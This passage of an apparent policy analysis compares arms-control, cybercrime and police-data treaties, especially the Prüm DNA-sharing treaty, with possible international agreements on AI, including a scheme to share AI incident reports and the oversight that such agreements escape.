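| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, containing 179 million small bombs |
| Withdrawals in 2025 and early 2026 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

The mine ban treaty's members have clearly done a great deal, but its effect on other states is harder to establish. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still do or keep the right to. But the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the public campaign against mines probably explains part of the change. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024, according to the Landmine Monitor,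 the campaigners' yearly survey. Wars in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine account for much of the increase.

The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that treaties like these can influence powerful states that never join. American policy on cluster munitions fit his argument from 2008 to 2017. In the summer of 2008, weeks after the Dublin meeting, the Pentagon promised to stop using its less reliable types after 2018. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. The stigma seems to have influenced the United States while the weapons were of little use to it, and much less once a large war made them valuable.

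The withdrawals support the same conclusion. All five states that left the landmine treaty border Russia, which never joined it and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. They said it was no longer safe to give up a weapon that Russia uses. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so leaving wasn't inevitable.

The landmine treaty's exit clause may have encouraged some members to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to give notice at least six months before it happens. Ukraine was already at war and couldn't withdraw this way, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for. An AI treaty with a similar clause would probably lead members that fear a war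 to leave in peacetime.

### The weaker protocol that failed in 2011

The cluster munition case also shows that pressure on the common talks can grow when the keenest states leave to write their own treaty, which is the opposite of what opponents of side treaties predict. Before Norway started its process, the United States had opposed negotiations on these weapons within the convention. In 2007 it dropped its opposition, and that November the convention's parties agreed to negotiate.

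In November 2011, members of the side treaty on cluster munitions helped to block a weaker protocol at the review conference of the global talks. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States said that it would have had to give up more than two million of its munitions. About fifty states, most of which had signed the stricter side treaty, rejected the draft, and it failed for lack of consensus.

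The protocol's opponents argued, reasonably, that a second treaty permitting the newer weapons could make them respectable again just as the stigma was growing. Its supporters replied that it would bind the states that held most of the world's stocks and weren't going to join the stricter treaty. The supporters' case looks stronger in hindsight, because a binding protocol might have made the American reversal of 2017 more difficult.

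Members of a strict AI agreement could face the same choice if the UN later proposed a weak obligation that the United States and China would accept. A clause preserving the stricter rules among members would help only partly. Members of the cluster munition treaty would also have kept their own ban, but they feared that a weaker rule would legitimise the weapons for everyone else.

### Cybercrime: one treaty by invitation, another by vote

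The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in 2001. It requires its parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into a computer or damaging data, and to give their police powers to preserve, search and hand over electronic evidence. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped draft it. As with the Council's AI convention, a state that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation and with every party's consent. About 80 states have joined.

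Russia, China and India have not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected above all to Article 32, which lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking its government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. India objected to joining a treaty it hadn't helped write. Developing countries also wanted more help with training and equipment than the convention offered. Joining would have given these governments a vote on later changes but no chance to reopen Article 32.

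States that were content with the Budapest Convention resisted a global treaty for years. At a UN crime congress in Brazil in 2010, the EU, the United States and others argued that the existing convention was enough, and a proposal for a new one failed. The General Assembly did not pass Russia's resolution to start negotiations until 2019, by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Members of the Budapest Convention already had what they needed and had a reason to protect it. Of all these cases, this one offers the best evidence for the claim that a side treaty delays a universal one.

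Once negotiations began in 2022, though, the older text made them much quicker. Delegates finished in August 2024, and the Assembly adopted the convention that December. They carried over most of the Budapest offences, including illegal access, interception, interference with data and systems, forgery and fraud. They also carried over most of the police powers and the network of contact points that answer requests day and night. Some things changed:

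- The UN text adds offences, including grooming children online and spreading intimate images without consent, as well as rules on recovering stolen assets and on technical assistance.
- It leaves out the Budapest offence of copyright infringement.
- It has no counterpart to the part of Article 32 that Russia disliked.
- It contains more explicit protection for human rights. Iran demanded a vote to delete one such paragraph and lost by 102 to 23.

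Most of Russia's proposals to cover extremism and other speech offences failed, so the treaty it initiated ended up closer to the Budapest Convention than Russia had wanted.

Human rights groups still fear the UN convention because it lets governments request electronic evidence on any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that severely. The Budapest Convention covers evidence of any crime, but the larger difference is who can send requests. Such powers seemed tolerable among states that had vetted one another, and became more worrying once every government could use them. AI incident reports would raise the same difficulty.

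The Budapest Convention thus delayed the start of negotiations on a universal treaty by about a decade and then shortened the drafting. It grew from about 65 parties to about 80 while the UN convention was being negotiated. Brazil joined Budapest in 2022 and also helped negotiate the UN convention, so governments can take part in both.

### What overlapping institutions do to one another

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a regime complex as a set of overlapping arrangements that have different members and purposes and no authority over one another. Scholars have studied such complexes in climate policy, health and trade. They disagree about whether the overlap does more good than harm, but some of their findings are directly relevant to side agreements.

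This is easiest to measure in trade, because tariffs are numbers. In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Nuno Limão (2006) found that the United States made smaller general tariff cuts on goods it already imported from its partners under special deals. A likely reason is that a cut for everyone takes away the partners' advantage. In *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?*, Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008) found the opposite in Latin America. A country that lowered a tariff for its partners tended to lower it for outsiders afterwards, unless it belonged to a customs union, whose members set their outside tariffs together.

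These results suggest that an AI club's confidential incident reports, which attract new members, also give existing members a reason to resist a universal agreement that would share the reports with everyone. The founders could reduce this problem by deciding at the start which benefits they will eventually open to all.

Separate institutions also tend to favour powerful states. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that these states prefer many narrow agreements because weaker states then find it harder to form coalitions across subjects. Powerful states can also move to another forum when they dislike the results in one. India has made a similar complaint at the WTO about losing its bargaining power. The argument fits AI fairly well, since only a few governments have enough diplomats and engineers to follow every summit, network and working group.

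### One AI body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) applied this history to AI before any of the current agreements existed. The paper finds that a central body would have more political weight, that governments would pay for one set of meetings instead of ten, and that countries with small budgets could take part more easily. But a large organisation is slow to set up and hard to change when the technology moves on, and it loses members as it makes their duties stricter. The paper concludes that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it were well designed, but worse if it locked in a poor design.

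Later authors mostly prefer many bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's paper gives three reasons: work on AI science, access and military use has to happen at the same time, some of that work is possible only in small groups, and informal arrangements can begin before anyone has ratified a treaty. The paper also acknowledges that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, duplicate work and make governments harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied states can go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body suits them. The paper recommends that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals in some of the talks. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly cooperation can fragment when major powers are at odds.

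In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call consolidation premature. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a failed connection, and argue that if several institutions try different approaches, others can take over when some fail. They concede that internet governance involves a narrower set of policy questions and that the internet's design has also helped harmful information spread.

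The internet comparison is weaker than it looks, because almost everyone who connects a computer gains by using the same protocols, while an AI developer can gain by following looser safety rules than its competitors. Redundancy therefore works well for research on testing, where a duplicated experiment is useful, but badly for limits on dangerous models, where a developer could choose the most lenient forum. Kerry and colleagues seem to partly accept this for military AI, since they write that no broader consensus is possible there unless the United States and China agree.

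Carnegie reported in 2024 that the search for a single institution had faded, but it seems to have resumed with the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026 for UN members to explore one. A small global body could work alongside smaller groups, keeping a public list of every agreement, its members and its definitions while the groups did the testing. This would be much easier to agree on than an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it would ease one of the burdens on countries that can't send a delegation to every meeting.

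### The countries outside every group

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI counted how many states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives included the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's drafting group and the declarations of the first two AI safety summits. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

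The number is easy to misread because it leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own work, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of that agency's members adopted in 2021. It is also two years old. About sixty governments signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, including newcomers such as Cambodia and Djibouti, so a fresh count would probably be somewhat lower. But the newest texts have done little to widen participation further. None of the six signatories known for certain to have joined the Paris Call of November 2026 is in Africa or Latin America.

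Staying outside an agreement matters partly because its members define the problem. In an interview in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Some developing countries asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. They feared a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to the other members. They wanted to discuss access, skills and development. Dwan sees broader agreement today that safety also deserves attention.

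This suspicion has some basis. A group of rich countries that shares test results and restricts powerful models could unintentionally make AI safer for its own citizens but less available to everyone else. Members could respond by offering outsiders something concrete, such as help with testing models in their own languages. Kerry and colleagues want technical standards bodies to admit more participants from poorer countries, partly because this would give the standards more legitimacy.

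When President Lula complained in September 2026 about companies that bypass the UN, he was objecting to what he called "a race with no ethical boundaries", according to Xinhua, not to agreements among governments. He might well welcome a treaty among some governments that regulated the companies. But Brazil has also objected to side treaties. It never joined the cluster munition treaty, partly because other states had negotiated it in parallel to the weapons convention, and Brazil considered that a poor way to reach universal rules.

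### What supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can do now

The Geneva conference of November 2026 did not settle whether its future "instrument" will be binding. So the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can keep drafting there, ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, or negotiate among themselves.

The number of supportive states depends on what they are asked to support. The General Assembly committee's call for negotiations won 163 votes, but Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, cites a count of 130 countries that favour a new treaty. NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. These counts come from different sources and used different methods, but support seems to shrink as the commitment becomes more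 definite. Fewer still might sign a ban without the main military powers. China, for example, votes for the yearly UN resolution in favour of the landmine treaty but has never joined the treaty.

Governments have said more in favour of staying in Geneva than of the other options, though mostly without enthusiasm. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). Another told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate" (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

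The mandate's length is a gain. The United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Before the conference, the seven states that asked for a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The final text roughly keeps Schialer's timetable but not the treaty he proposed. Supporters will know by 2028 whether the convention can produce results, which wasn't true of the previous ten years of talks.

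A two-year delay may still do harm. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet that anyone uses fully autonomous lethal weapons. But activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If the activists are right, armies will have more to give up each year.

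After the conference, the Red Cross told states that they "must find a way to deliver" on the vote of the 163, Anews reported, but it didn't say in which forum. If the UN General Assembly opened treaty talks, no single state could veto them, and every UN member could attend, including the roughly 65 that don't belong to the weapons convention. The talks would therefore be a multilateral process in their own right, and the resulting treaty would not be a side agreement.

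Two earlier treaties differed in whether they later won over reluctant states. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, but joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly also opened the negotiations that led to the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, but no nuclear-armed state took part in them or has joined the treaty since. The major arms exporters had taken part in negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, which probably made it easier for some reluctant states to accept later.

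No government seems to have announced a separate process in the days after the conference. The view that serious states must now pursue rules "elsewhere" is Løvold's own. The closest any government came to a warning was Pakistan's statement, on the conference's second day, that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

A separate treaty could be ready soon. The landmine treaty was signed 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, and the cluster munition treaty took about two years. But Pakistan and Brazil, which have both pressed for action in Geneva, might stay outside a third treaty made this way. Pakistan belongs to neither of the earlier treaties, and Brazil belongs only to the landmine treaty.

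The stigma would also be harder to create. Investigators can dig up a mine or photograph an unexploded bomblet, but an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a soldier steers. Many armies had also decided by 1997 they could manage without antipersonnel mines, whereas they are now investing heavily in autonomy. The experience with Ukraine suggests that a ban the main users have not joined is weakest where armies find the weapon most useful.

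It therefore makes sense for the treaty's supporters to stay in Geneva until 2028, write a complete protocol there and say now that they will take it to the General Assembly if someone blocks it. In 2007, a rival process helped persuade the United States to negotiate on cluster munitions. The warning would carry more weight if Brazil and Pakistan joined in, because the military powers could hardly dismiss it as the project of a few European governments and their campaigners.

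## The Prüm treaty: police data shared by seven states, then by the whole EU

The best older parallel for AI incident sharing is a treaty on sharing sensitive police data. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain signed it in Prüm, Germany, on 27 May 2005. It lets each country's police search the others' databases of DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Three years later, most of the treaty became EU law with very little examination.

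The fullest account from the time is *Prüm* (2007), the report of an inquiry by the European Union Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament.

### Why seven states left the EU track

In November 2004 the EU's leaders asked the European Commission to draft a law that would let a police officer in any member state obtain information held by the police of another, a system that was supposed to be working by January 2008. Germany and Austria were already planning their own treaty. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them, and France and Spain came in at the last moment. The negotiators gave the talks so little publicity that the president of the European Parliament admitted, five months after the signing, that he had never heard of the treaty.

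At the time, EU laws on police cooperation needed the consent of all 25 members. Germany's interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, later said the seven had thought EU procedures would take too long. Jonathan Faull, the Commission official responsible for this field, said in evidence to the House of Lords European Union Committee that he imagined they had expected to move faster with like-minded neighbours (*Select Committee on European Union Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). He regretted that they had not worked within the EU from the start.

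The EU-wide talks had not stalled when the seven states signed the treaty, because the Commission had not yet published its proposal and nobody had objected to it. The proposal, published in October 2005, went further than the treaty by also covering ballistics, telephone data and civil registers. But in March 2006 the interior ministers of the six largest members recommended the Prüm model, and a year later negotiations on the Commission's text had stopped. The treaty probably produced results sooner than the Commission's proposal would have, but it also helped to end a broader plan that governments had barely discussed.

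The seven could have gone ahead inside the EU through a procedure called enhanced cooperation, which involved the Commission and the European Parliament. It required at least eight members, so the group was one state short, though it soon found others willing to join. The committee concluded that the treaty may have breached the letter of the members' duty of loyalty to the European Community, and had certainly breached its spirit. The British government disagreed, arguing that the duty doesn't prevent some members from cooperating more closely. No court settled the question, because the EU's courts had very limited powers over police cooperation at the time.

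### How a search works

The treaty did not create a central database. Each country keeps its own data and lets the others send queries to it. Suppose the Austrian police find blood at a burglary and want to know whether Germany has the burglar's DNA on file:

1. Austria sends the DNA profile, which is a set of numbers without a name.
2. Germany's computer compares it with the stored profiles and answers "hit" or "no hit". A hit comes with a reference number but no personal details.
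3. An Austrian expert compares the two profiles to check that the match is real.
4. If Austria wants the person's name, it sends a separate request, and German law decides what Germany may hand over.

The EU version requires replies to DNA queries within 15 minutes and to fingerprint queries within 24 hours. Vehicle searches have only one step, in which the system returns the keeper's details within ten seconds, before any official has considered the request.

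The treaty's best safeguard is the separate request for a name. A search reveals almost nothing about people who don't match, and the country that holds the data can still refuse to identify someone who does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2007), who advises the EU's institutions on privacy, preferred this indirect access to the direct access the Commission had proposed.

### The merger of 2007 and 2008

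The treaty's first article gave its parties three years from its entry into force to propose incorporating it into EU law, "on the basis of an assessment of experience". It entered into force between Austria and Spain on 1 November 2006 and for Germany on 23 November. In January 2007, Germany took over the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, where governments adopt laws. On 15 January it asked the interior and justice ministers of all 27 members whether they supported taking the treaty's contents into EU law "1-to-1". A draft was ready four days later, and by mid-February the ministers had agreed to incorporate nearly all the parts on police cooperation.

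Apart from two chapters, the first draft copied the treaty's main provisions word for word. The merger removed three things:

- The rules on armed air marshals and on immigration advisers were left out from the start, because they belonged to a part of EU law with different procedures.
- Britain insisted on removing an article that let officers cross a border without permission to avert an immediate danger. Ireland opposed it too, according to European Sources Online's *Hustinx attacks Prüm treaty over lack of transparency*.

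The ministers reached political agreement in June 2007. On 23 June 2008 the Council adopted two decisions, one with the main rules and one with the technical details.

Every member had a veto, yet the supervisor complained that the states outside the treaty were "denied a real say in the choice of rules". That slightly overstates the problem, since Britain got an article removed. The British government also reported in the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Government and Commission Responses Session 2006-07* (2007) that it had won a narrower rule on sharing vehicle data. But the veto was not enough to reopen the main part of the design, the system for DNA and fingerprints. The seven had just changed their national laws to fit the treaty, or were about to, and didn't want to change them again. A state that refused outright also risked the others going ahead without it through enhanced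 cooperation.

### What the governments had not examined

When the Commission proposes a law, it supplies an explanatory memorandum and an impact assessment. In 2007, governments that proposed a police law themselves did not have to do this, and Faull said that in practice they never did.

The House of Lords European Union Committee found that the German presidency had provided neither document and no estimate of the system's cost to the whole EU. Germany had put its own costs at about €900,000. After a technical workshop in Wiesbaden in March 2007, British experts estimated that Britain would have to spend £31 million, around fifty times the German figure at the exchange rate then. Britain had by far the largest DNA database in the EU, which explains some of the difference. The figures from the treaty's members also left out project and business costs.

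The draft did not require the collection of statistics on searches. It also overlapped with another EU law on exchanging police information, which governments had adopted only in December 2006 and had not yet tried. The committee recommended yearly statistics from every country and a full evaluation by the Commission. The British government replied that the draft did require a Commission report within four years.

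The European Parliament received the draft on 28 February and had until 7 June to give its non-binding opinion, barely more than the legal minimum of three months. This deadline left ministers two working days to consider the opinion before they met on 12 June. The committee thought the presidency was respecting the formalities but had little intention of being influenced by the result. Parliament supported the plan by 529 votes to 65 but asked for stronger data protection, according to *Europees Parlement vóór meer samenwerking in bestrijden terrorisme en criminaliteit*.

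The supervisor published an opinion on his own initiative that April, because nobody had asked for his advice. The seven had described their treaty as a "laboratory" for exchanging data, but they proposed extending it to the whole EU before most of them had tried it. His best argument was that the system would be harder to run on that scale. Two neighbours with experienced DNA laboratories can telephone each other when a result looks odd, but this is much harder among 27 countries, some of which had never run a DNA database. He also pointed out that the draft didn't specify whether DNA searches were for all crimes or only serious ones, or whose profiles the databases could contain. He wanted the EU to adopt general data protection rules for police work first. The EU adopted such rules in November 2008, five months after the Prüm decisions, and left Prüm's own privacy rules in place.

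### Germany's defence

The German presidency declined to give evidence to the Lords inquiry, but the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Select Committee on European Union Tenth Report* reprints its ambassador's earlier answer to a written question. He argued that incorporating the treaty into EU law would include every member state rather than let a like-minded group leave the others behind. Linking existing databases also avoided a complex central system. The presidency later added that the treaty already contained carefully drafted privacy rules, and the supervisor agreed that they were carefully drafted.

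Germany's main argument was that the system worked. In about six weeks, checking German traces from unsolved crimes against Austria's database had produced some 1,500 matches, and checking Austrian traces against Germany's had produced about 1,400. The British government found this persuasive. It accepted that proposals should normally come with an impact assessment, but thought practical experience could sometimes provide the same evidence.

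Results from a working system are often better evidence than a forecast, but these came from only a few weeks in two neighbouring countries that share a language. Tony Bunyan of Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, pointed out that the first comparison also clears a backlog of old cases. Faull conceded that the early numbers might not last. They were also counts of matches, which don't necessarily lead to convictions.

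The crimes were mostly less serious than the treaty's supporters had suggested. Of 1,510 hits from German cases, 885 were for theft and 41 for homicide or murder. The published breakdown had no figure for terrorism, the first crime named in the treaty's title. Solving thefts is useful, but it is a weaker reason for haste than fighting terrorism or murder.

### Costs and delays after 2008

The deadline for connecting the databases was 26 August 2011. Only ten countries had fully implemented the main decision by the end of that year, according to the House of Lords European Union Committee's *The United Kingdom's participation in Prüm* (2015). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 7 June 2012* (2012) launched Estonia's DNA exchange more than nine months after the deadline. In 2016 the Commission began legal proceedings against several countries that were behind, including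 Italy and Greece. The Council was still adopting launch decisions in November 2018, including *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1801* (2018).

The technology was expensive and complicated, and some countries had to build a DNA database before they could share one. Britain said it was late because it was changing its law on keeping DNA and because the Home Office had little money.

Britain left Prüm in December 2014, when the EU's Lisbon Treaty allowed it to leave a large group of older police laws. One reason was that the Commission could soon have taken countries to the EU's Court of Justice for implementing Prüm late, and Britain risked a fine of at least €9.6 million. The government promised to test the system and let parliament decide whether to rejoin.

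In the trial, Britain compared 2,513 DNA profiles from crime scenes with the databases of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. It found 71 matches with a known person, or 2.8% of the sample, and 47 with a trace from another crime scene. The verified matches with a person included cases of rape, murder and arson. This result is much more useful than the German one because the number of profiles searched is known. Meanwhile, the estimated cost of rejoining had fallen to about £13.5 million, less than half the 2007 estimate.

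### Fifty false hits from a one-in-a-billion chance

Organisations that the British government consulted were most worried that police abroad would suspect an innocent person because of a false match. This can happen even when the test is extremely reliable.

Suppose that the police compare 50,000 profiles from crime scenes with 1,000,000 stored profiles. That makes 50 billion comparisons. If two different people's profiles match by chance once in a billion comparisons, the police should expect 50 false hits. (These are invented numbers, not Prüm data.)

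The damage done by 50 false hits depends on the number of true ones. If there are 950 true hits, one hit in twenty points to the wrong person, but if there are only 50, half of all hits do. A detective who has heard that the chance of a coincidence is one in a billion could easily treat every hit as near-certain proof.

Adding countries makes the problem worse. Ten databases of a million profiles each would produce about 500 false hits. True hits would also increase, but probably by less, because a burglar from Salzburg is much more likely to be on file in Munich than in Lisbon. The results from Germany and Austria could therefore have looked excellent even if the same rules worked badly across the whole EU.

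The annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2008/616/JHA* (2008) sets the rules for a match. A DNA profile records two numbers at each of several loci, which are places on the DNA where people differ. The annex lists 24 loci, but two profiles need to agree at only six of them to match. A near match, in which one number differs, is also allowed if at least six other loci match fully.

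Suppose the one-in-a-billion chance applies to six loci, and each further locus makes a coincidental match ten times rarer. Requiring ten loci would then reduce the expected number of false hits from 50 to 0.005, or about one in every 200 repeats of the whole search. But old or damaged blood may yield only a few loci, so a stricter rule also misses some real criminals.

The expert's check after a hit can find a typing error, but it can't distinguish two people who have the same numbers at all the loci compared. To tell them apart, a laboratory has to test more loci, if enough of the sample is left.

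Britain decided to set stricter rules than the EU's minimum. It would automatically share only crime-scene profiles with more than eight loci, and would identify a person only after a match at ten or more. Other countries could search only the profiles of convicted people. They would have to make a formal legal request for suspects under 18.

The British parliament again had little time to examine the decision. The government published 236 pages of analysis in September 2015 without a recommendation, and announced only on 26 November that it wanted to rejoin. The House of Lords (2015) debated the question on 9 December. The House of Lords European Union Committee called this treatment of parliament disdainful, though it supported rejoining and considered most of its concerns from 2007 resolved. Parliament agreed, and Britain began exchanging DNA data in 2019. It shared only convicted people's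 data at first, but the government agreed in 2020 to share suspects' data as well, after pressure from the EU.

### The assessment of 2021

In December 2021 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace most of the Prüm rules, and this time it published an impact assessment. The assessment examined why so many connections were still missing. Every country had to set up a separate link with every other, which meant 351 links for 27 countries. The Commission proposed a central router that would pass on queries without storing the databases. The assessment also compared options for adding facial images and police records, speeding up the second step, and giving Europol, the EU's police agency, a role. It estimated the costs and considered the effects on privacy.

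In March 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission had not sufficiently shown a need to exchange police records. It also wanted to limit DNA and face searches to serious crimes, having raised much the same issue about DNA in 2007. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argued that the Commission had not shown the expansion to be necessary or proportionate. After more than a decade of the system's operation, there was still little systematic evidence on how many Prüm matches had led to convictions.

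The regulation the EU adopted in March 2024 addressed some of these criticisms. Countries may choose whether to exchange police records, and they may search facial images only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison. That still includes many crimes that most people wouldn't call serious. The assessment gave critics a document to challenge and probably helped them win some changes, but it lacked statistics because nobody had collected them.

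### What an assessment in 2007 would have caught

| Later problem | Would an assessment have caught it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Costs far above Germany's figure | Yes | A single workshop revealed the difference |
| Most countries missed the 2011 deadline | Probably | Some had no DNA database, which a survey would have shown |
| Chance matches at six loci | Only if it covered the technical annex | The calculation needs little more than the size of the databases |
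| Little evidence on convictions | Probably | The Lords committee asked for yearly statistics at the time |
| Britain's departure in 2014 | No | It depended on a later treaty and on British politics |

Assessors could easily have missed the rule on six loci, because it was in the second, technical decision. The supervisor wasn't asked for advice on that decision either, according to the European Parliament's *Cross-border cooperation to combat terrorism and cross-border crime* (2007). He had to publish another opinion on his own initiative, in December 2007, and he recommended an open discussion of the annex. Anyone who assessed only the main decision would have seen a sensible system of anonymous searches, but not the number of loci, which determines how often a search points to the wrong person.

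With a proper assessment, the EU would probably still have adopted Prüm, since nearly every government wanted it. But it might have required more DNA loci, set a later deadline and collected better statistics. The ministers hurried to reach agreement by June 2007, but the Council took another year to formally adopt the decisions. Officials could have written an assessment during that year with hardly any delay.

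Countries could repair some of the damage later because a hit doesn't include a name. Britain was able to require ten matching loci before identifying anyone, without asking the other members to change the common rule. The costs and delays were harder to undo, and nobody knows how many people the police investigated because of a chance match.

### Sharing AI incidents in the same way

Several things about Prüm would probably recur in an agreement among governments or AI companies to share incident reports:

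- **Search first, details later.** A member could ask whether others had seen a certain malicious file or attack pattern, and receive only a yes or no. It would then request the logs separately, under the law of the country that holds them.
- **False matches.** Many harmless AI agents use the same software tools and network addresses as harmful ones. If members compare millions of logs, even a very rare coincidence will lead them to suspect the wrong user or company.
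- **An impressive start.** The first exchange would bring out years of unreported jailbreaks. Members shouldn't use that number to predict later results, or to persuade others to join.
- **Unequal costs.** A company with a hundred times as many users will have far more records to search and more requests to answer, so the founders' costs are a poor guide to everyone else's.
- **Decisions in the annex.** The definition of an incident and the threshold for a match may matter more than the main text, which is the part that politicians are likely to read.

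In other respects the comparison makes an AI agreement look safer than it would be. The Prüm states already shared a legal order. States outside the treaty could veto the merger, the European Parliament had a right to give its opinion, and an independent supervisor could publish his objections without being asked. The EU's Court of Justice had little power over the system at first, but gained much more in 2014. These institutions did not prevent a hurried merger, but they put its flaws on the public record and later provided a way to put pressure on countries that were late in implementing it. Twelve states sharing reports of AI incidents worldwide would have no common parliament or court, and a contract among three companies would not even need approval from national parliaments, as the Prüm treaty did.

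Data on AI incidents are also less standardized than DNA profiles. Forensic laboratories had used the profiles for years and agreed on what a locus was, whereas AI developers have no common definition of a loss-of-control incident. Two honest companies could describe the same event so differently that no search would connect their reports. An AI agreement could therefore miss many real matches as well as produce false ones, so its members would need to test their definitions on old incidents before relying on a "no hit".

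## What is lost without impact assessment and public scrutiny

The Prüm treaty at least needed approval from its members' parliaments and faced public criticism before it became EU law. A non-binding AI agreement might avoid both. The fifth premise requires the loss to be bearable, and that depends on which checks are missing, because different checks catch different mistakes.

### What each safeguard can catch

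Suppose again that twelve states agree to report loss-of-control incidents to one another within 72 hours.

An impact assessment would estimate what this costs and how many reports would be false alarms, and examine whether something simpler would work just as well. But it would cover only the questions officials think to ask.

Consultation brings in knowledge and interests that officials lack. A hospital could explain that a warning is useless unless it identifies the software to switch off. A small developer could point out that it has no staff on call at weekends. But well-funded groups respond most. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee compared about 1,700 comments on forty American federal rules with the changes agencies then made, and found that the agencies moved towards what business wanted.

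Parliamentary approval lets members of parliament decide whether to consent to an agreement, and no impact assessment can make that judgement for them. They may refuse an agreement that works perfectly because they don't want foreign governments to hold the data at all. But they usually have to accept or reject a finished text, and are unlikely to notice a badly chosen number in an annex.

Publication and court review allow an agreement's flaws to be corrected later. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice stopped a signed agreement on sending air passengers' data to Canada, partly because it allowed the transfer of sensitive data without good enough reason. But courts apply existing law, so they can't reject an agreement for being expensive or useless. People also can't challenge an agreement they don't know about.

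### Which agreements avoid these checks

| | Binding agreement | Non-binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of the Senate for a treaty; for most executive agreements, a report to Congress | A report to Congress if the agreement is significant, with exceptions |
| United Kingdom | 21 sitting days before Parliament, if the treaty needs ratification | No legal duty to involve Parliament |
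| European Union | Parliament's consent in most fields; the Court can give an opinion first | The Council's approval, but no vote in Parliament |

More than nine in ten of the United States' binding international agreements are executive agreements, which presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Congress has authorised many of them in advance, often in very general terms. A 1972 law required the State Department to send Congress the texts, but Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway found in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020) that the reporting was incomplete and that the public often couldn't learn the agreements' legal basis.

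Congress tightened this law in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report agreements every month and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. The duty now extends to non-binding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy, which should include the US–China incident channel. But it exempts non-binding agreements made under the powers of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which might well run such a channel. The reform mainly gives Congress information, and to stop an agreement Congress would still have to legislate or withhold money.

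In Britain, the House of Commons can block ratification by voting against a treaty, and can repeat the vote if the government tries again. The House of Lords can only make the government explain itself. Neither house can amend the treaty or is guaranteed a debate on it. The rules don't cover non-binding agreements or most of the technical decisions that committees later make under a treaty.

Britain's asylum agreement with Rwanda shows what can happen without such scrutiny. In April 2022 Britain signed a non-binding memorandum on sending some asylum seekers there, so Parliament had no formal chance to object. The Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023 because Rwanda might return refugees to the countries they had fled. The government then signed a binding treaty and ratified it even though the Lords had voted for a delay. The courts caught the problem only because people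 knew they faced deportation and could sue. Someone whose chat logs appear in a confidential AI incident report would probably never find out.

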